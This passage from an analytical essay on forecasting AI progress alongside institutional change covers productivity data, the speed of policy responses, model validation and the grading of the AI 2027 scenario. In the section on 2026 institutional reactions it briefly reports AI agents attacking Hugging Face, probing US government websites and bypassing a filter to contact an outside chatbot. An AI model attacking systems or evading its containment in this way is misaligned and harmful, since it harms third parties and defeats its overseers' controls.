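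The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, September 2026). Software releases rose by 30 percent, and downloads did not rise to match. Coding activity belongs to the application stage because it indicates how much a tool helps the person using it. Releases depend on testing, review and decisions about what to ship, and downloads depend on whether people want the software.

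The formula for the 100-day project gives a rough idea of what such a gap could mean. If coding became 2.8 times as fast and releases came 1.3 times as often, coding would have taken about 36 percent of the time needed for a release, with the other 64 percent unchanged. Infinitely fast coding would then raise releases by no more than 56 percent. This is only an illustration, because the 2.8 comes from the largest effect, a 180 percent increase in coding activity, and more activity is not exactly the same as faster coding. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this pattern, but it leaves open whether AI will take over testing and review next, as their critics would expect.

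### How quickly institutions reacted in 2026

AI developers reacted to accidents within weeks. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI traced the attack to its agents on 20 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

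The next pause may have come faster still. On 20 September an agent in training got around a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and by 25 September OpenAI had said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. Even for an event this recent, the measured lag depends on which trigger the analyst picks. It is five days from the filter incident and at least several weeks from the summer incidents.

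These pauses changed what happened inside the company, but OpenAI decided when they began, what they covered and when they would end. A company can also withdraw a commitment as easily as it made it. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards.

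Governments also produced agreements quickly. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, according to the Associated Press (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). Five days later, Gizmodo reported, Trump chose Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", but the accord remains voluntary and no court can enforce it.

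Binding rules took longer. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models, was final by April 2026. WXXI News reported in *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* that developers have to register from November and that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. So in early October 2026 the state could not yet have punished anyone under it. Legislators can also postpone a start date, as the EU did with its duties for high-risk AI.

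An analyst who estimated the institutional lag from announcements in 2026 would get days or weeks. The time from ChatGPT's release to the day the RAISE Act takes effect is just over four years, and the first penalty or inspection would come later than that. A model that used the shorter figure for enforcement as well as announcements would show courts and inspectors restraining companies years before they could. It would probably also treat a pause that a company can end at any time as permanent.

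Four years is still fast compared with the decades Britain took to regulate its cotton mills. But when an AI law takes effect, it is closer to the Factory Act of 1802, which was not enforced, than to the Act of 1833, which created inspectors. We will know how fast institutions have adapted to AI only when regulators have inspected companies, found violations and made the companies change what they do.

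## How can a combined model be tested and used?

A model that combines AI progress with changes in firms, laws and public opinion is most useful before those changes happen, which is also when it is hardest to test. Researchers can compare it with past data, but a good fit is weak evidence that the model is correct, because quite different causes can produce the same curve.

### Why a good fit proves little

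Suppose accounting software spreads among firms along an S-shaped curve. One modeller explains this by imitation. Firms copy others that already have the software, so the share x that uses it grows at the rate

dx/dt = 0.5·x·(1 − x)

Another modeller thinks that firms ignore one another and buy once the price falls below what the software is worth to them. If the price falls steadily, and most firms value the software about equally while a few value it much more or much less, adoption can follow

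x = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(t − h)))

where t is the year and h is the year in which half of all firms have bought it. This is exactly the solution of the imitation equation, so adoption figures can't show which modeller is right. The models differ if the supplier stops cutting the price once 10 percent of firms have the software. Five years later, 58 percent of firms use it in the imitation model, and still only 10 percent in the price model.

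Past data also cover only past conditions. If AI has never put more than 2 percent of a country's workers out of a job, two models can make the same predictions about how legislators respond to losses of that size and completely different ones about losses of 20 percent. Moore and colleagues had this problem when they calibrated their climate model on eight years of slowly changing opinion. The problem is worse for transformative AI, which lies far outside the conditions that past data cover.

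Some published curves have never been tested against data. In *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Costa and Aparicio (2025) draw S-shaped curves for economic growth, social well-being and technology, using parameters they chose themselves. They assume the S-shape, so it can't count as a finding. In their equations, more AI in education raises the ceiling of each curve but never changes when the rise comes, and the three outcomes don't affect one another.

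### Testing a model on electricity

A harder test is to run a model on an earlier technology using only the data people had at the time. For example, a forecaster in 1909 might have fitted a logistic curve to the share of American factory power supplied by electric motors, which was just under 5 percent in 1899 and 25 percent in 1909. That curve reaches about 68 percent in 1919 and 93 percent in 1929. The actual shares were 53 and 78 percent.

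The same forecaster knows that output per hour of work has been growing by 14 or 15 percent a decade. Extending that trend gives an index of 191 for 1919, very close to the actual 187. For 1929 it gives 218, but the actual figure was 322. A ten-year test ending in 1919 would have made the trend look excellent, even though it failed over the next decade.

A combined model ought to do better than these two extrapolations, but modellers today know what happened. They will be tempted to build in the facts that firms put a motor on every machine and that mass immigration ended. One safeguard is to set the parameters using data on steam and computers, then apply the model to electrification without changing them. Success would suggest that the equations apply to more than one technology, though whether they apply to AI would still be a matter of judgment.

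### Testing the parts of a model

A forecast can also get the right date because two errors cancel out, so it helps to check several variables at once. Checking only spending, for example, would have missed a large error in Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast of transformative AI. According to a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, she came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing a dollar would buy, but she assumed that algorithms would improve by 30 percent a year when the real rate was 200 percent. Over five years, algorithms would become 3.7 times as efficient at the first rate and 243 times as efficient at the second.

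A modeller can also switch off one feedback at a time, refit the model to the data, and see whether the fit gets worse. If it doesn't, the data don't support that feedback, even if the forecast depends heavily on it.

Switching feedbacks off also shows how much each one matters inside the model, but their separate effects don't sum to their combined effect. Suppose two reinforcing loops have gains of 0.4 and 0.3. Together they multiply a disturbance by 1/(1 − 0.7), or 3.3. Without the 0.4 loop the multiplier is 1.4, and without the 0.3 loop it is 1.7. The two reductions add up to 3.6, which is more than the entire response, because each loop amplifies the other's effect. Switching feedbacks off in pairs is therefore useful as well.

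None of this helps much if the whole structure is wrong. For that, modellers need a rival with different causes. In one model legislators might respond to unemployment, and in another to accidents. Both could fit the past, so the thing to look for is the earliest date at which their forecasts differ. If AI causes serious accidents before it causes much unemployment, the accident model has new laws arriving sooner, and the date of the first law is evidence for one model over the other. (Both could still be wrong.)

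### Grading AI 2027

The closest thing to a live test so far involves a written scenario, *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote it with the stated goal of predictive accuracy and included many dated figures. They considered 2027 the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence to arrive, although their median dates were somewhat later.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (February 2026) graded a scenario they had co-written. They gave each measure a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, the scenario had the leading company's valuation reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that valuation in October, six months after publication, which on the simplest calculation is a pace of one-third.

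They then combined the results by category, which gave 58 to 66 percent, and reported a pace of roughly 65 percent. The individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84. The figures differ because 7 of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which had mostly grown on schedule. If those seven had each scored 100 percent and the other eight, spread evenly over four categories, had each scored 50, the average would be 73 percent across predictions but 60 percent across categories.

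At 65 percent of the predicted pace, the 33 months of progress from April 2025 to the end of 2027 would take 51 months, so the superintelligence that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would arrive in mid-2029. This calculation assumes that the world is following the same path more slowly. A single number for pace can't represent a different path, such as one with a two-year legal ban on large training runs.

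A note added to the grading in July 2026 raised the estimate to about 75 percent. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70 to 90 percent, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. The increase is not only due to faster progress, because the AI Futures Project had also dropped some older predictions, including those for benchmarks in mid-2025.

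The table lists some of the graded predictions from both rounds.

| Subject | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Technical | Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 1.04 times the predicted pace on one curve, 0.66 on the curve first published, which contained an error |
| Technical | How much AI speeds up AI research | Well behind |
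| Business | $18 billion in annualised revenue for the leading company | About $20 billion |
| Business | The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | 0 to 2 months |
| Opinion | AI becomes more prominent among the public's concerns | No rise in the chosen survey by August 2026, the largest error |
| Politics | China's government brings its AI projects together by mid-2026 | No sign of it |

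The predictions in the last two rows matter most for a combined model, and both missed. Two predictions are too few to show that politics and opinion are harder to forecast than technology. The AI Futures Project also wonders whether it chose a poor survey, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year ago. But a score of 65 or 75 percent mainly reflects predictions about computing power, benchmarks and business, so it provides almost no evidence about the scenario's predictions of what presidents and protesters will do.

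### Can forecasters grade themselves?

*AI 2027* gave its figures before the events, which makes its grading more credible. So do the published spreadsheet of results, the preference for the averaging method that made the forecasts look worse, and the admission that some of the correct statements about how companies train AI were already true when written.

But the AI Futures Project also chose the measures, the weights and the predictions to drop, and judged for itself whether the vaguer passages had come true. The blog Second Thoughts objected that, by the project's own estimate, AI's speed-up of research was only 17 percent of what it had predicted, and that the 65 percent came mostly from things like benchmark scores and data centres. The project replied that this measure is arguably too harsh. A trial by METR had since led it to lower its estimate for early 2025, so the scenario had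 started from too high a figure.

Outside assessments of the scenario vary just as much. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found its predictions running only about a month late by the end of September 2025, though its author noted that these were the easiest predictions to verify. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compared the scenario with OpenAI's data on real work inside the company and found that the length of task AI could handle grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implies. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear right answers, which probably explains part of the disagreement.

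Modellers should also compare a forecast with other people's forecasts. According to the AI Futures Project, survey respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88 percent by the end of 2025, but it was 81 percent. They also expected AI companies to earn about half the revenue they did. *AI 2027* also overestimated the SWE-bench score but came close on revenue. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, which analyses the survey, was a joint project with the AI Futures Project, so it isn't fully independent either.

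### The surprise of November 2026

In August the AI Futures Project made three estimates of when AI would take over programming, based respectively on the length of coding tasks, the speed-up of programmers and company revenue. The dates were similar, which Lifland and colleagues took as a somewhat encouraging sign that their forecasts were robust.

In a report on Anthropic published on 5 November, METR estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this put AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their own model, less than three months old, had given such an acceleration less than a 4 percent chance. The three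 methods used in August had agreed, but they all set the parameters of the same model, so comparing their results couldn't reveal a fault in the model.

However, METR's estimate is too uncertain to serve as a firm benchmark for the model. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders can't yet tell how much of the error comes from the model and how much from the estimate.

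### When a forecast changes the outcome

Forecasts of AI can also change what they predict, a problem called reflexivity. A forecast that AI will soon do most office work may lead investors to pay for more data centres, which would make this happen sooner, or lead legislators to restrict AI, which would delay it.

Suppose 100,000 accountants would lose their jobs if nobody expected it, and every two job losses in a published forecast lead legislators to prevent one. If F is the forecast, actual losses are

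100,000 − 0.5·F

A forecast of 100,000 would then be double the actual number, because only 50,000 people would lose their jobs. A forecast of about 66,700 would come true. But if legislators acted only when the forecast passed 80,000, and then cut losses to 40,000, no published forecast would come true. Any forecast above 80,000 would lead to 40,000 losses, and any other forecast would lead to 100,000.

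*AI 2027* comes from a group that is also trying to influence policy. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, and the group has published proposals for regulating AI companies. If Congress adopted them and AI progress slowed, the forecast would turn out to be wrong, but it would have been useful partly because it helped prevent what it predicted.

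Since August the group has forecast only what would happen if AI developed as fast as is technically feasible. This keeps the forecast meaningful after a new law passes. It also makes the forecast harder to grade, because the group can attribute any delay to a law or a pause, and OpenAI has already paused some training twice. The group could reduce this problem by stating in advance how many months it would subtract for a given pause. A forecaster could also seal a prediction until its date has passed, which prevents the prediction from influencing the outcome but doesn't help anyone who has to decide now.

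### RAND's advice on using forecasts

In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one date. Military planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan because it is plausible and would be serious, without first agreeing on its probability. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat a rapid arrival of advanced AI the same way.

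They also want forecasters to answer conditional questions. A minister who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance doesn't know whether a new law would change that chance. It would be more useful to know that the chance is 20 percent under current law and 8 percent if companies need a licence (invented figures). Only a model that includes the law can produce both numbers, which is a good practical reason to build one.

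Another main proposal is to agree on triggers, which are observable events that would make planners reconsider their plans. Examples include AI completing several-week software projects on its own and the automation of more than half of AI research. Planners should also match the evidence to the decision, basing safety rules on AI capabilities and help for workers on job losses and productivity.

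Triggers have two weaknesses. The first is that companies hold most of the data on automated research, and the redactions in METR's report show how little of it outsiders may see. The second is that a trigger can come too late. If a new training programme takes three years to set up and job losses begin one year after the trigger, the first workers to lose their jobs wait two years for help. Sarma and colleagues recommend monitoring more than once a year and having independent bodies test the influential models, but more frequent monitoring doesn't reduce the time needed to set up the programme.

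### One technical path, two institutional delays

Scenarios often differ mainly in how fast the technology improves. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* groups five scenarios under three rates of technical progress, but also uses other uncertainties, such as international cooperation, to distinguish scenarios with the same rate.

The same idea applies to accounting. Let T be the share of accounting work that software can do, and I the share that the rules allow firms to let software do. In the earlier lag equation, the delay τ is 2 years in one scenario and 8 in the other. All the figures here are invented.

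| Year | Software can do | Rules allow, short delay | Rules allow, long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 50% | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 36% |
| 8 | 80% | 77% | 54% |

Benchmark scores would be the same in both scenarios, because the software is the same. Job losses would eventually differ, but the rate at which regulators approve new uses would differ much sooner. Suppose firms apply at the start for permission for 100 uses that the software can already handle. With an average delay of 2 years, regulators approve about 39 in the first year, and with an average delay of 8 years, about 12. More than 25 approvals would suggest the shorter delay. The count would be less reliable if a single court ruling settled dozens of applications at once.

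Suppose a professional body has to decide how many accountants to recruit. People currently do the work of 800 full-time jobs, and 10 percent of them leave each year. If the total amount of work stays the same, the profession will need 400 people after four years with the short delay and 636 with the long one. For simplicity, this example assumes that new recruits are useful immediately.

| Policy | Result with the short delay | Result with the long delay |
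|---|---|---|
| Recruit nobody for four years | 125 too many | 111 too few |
| Replace everyone who leaves | 400 too many | 164 too many |
| Recruit 40 in the first year, then nobody if approvals are fast, or 30 a year if they are slow | 154 too many | 1 too few |

With the short delay, waiting for the count of approvals leaves 29 more surplus accountants than recruiting nobody does, but with the long delay, waiting avoids almost the entire shortage. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly says in *Quickly, There's No Time* that plans for superintelligence should work whether it arrives in 2027 or later.

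The professional body loses little by waiting here because it can decide on recruits one year at a time. Individuals often can't spread out their decisions this way. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* gives the example of law school, where most of the cost comes at the start and the benefit is spread over a career. A student has to decide based on a guess about AI before any regulator has approved anything.
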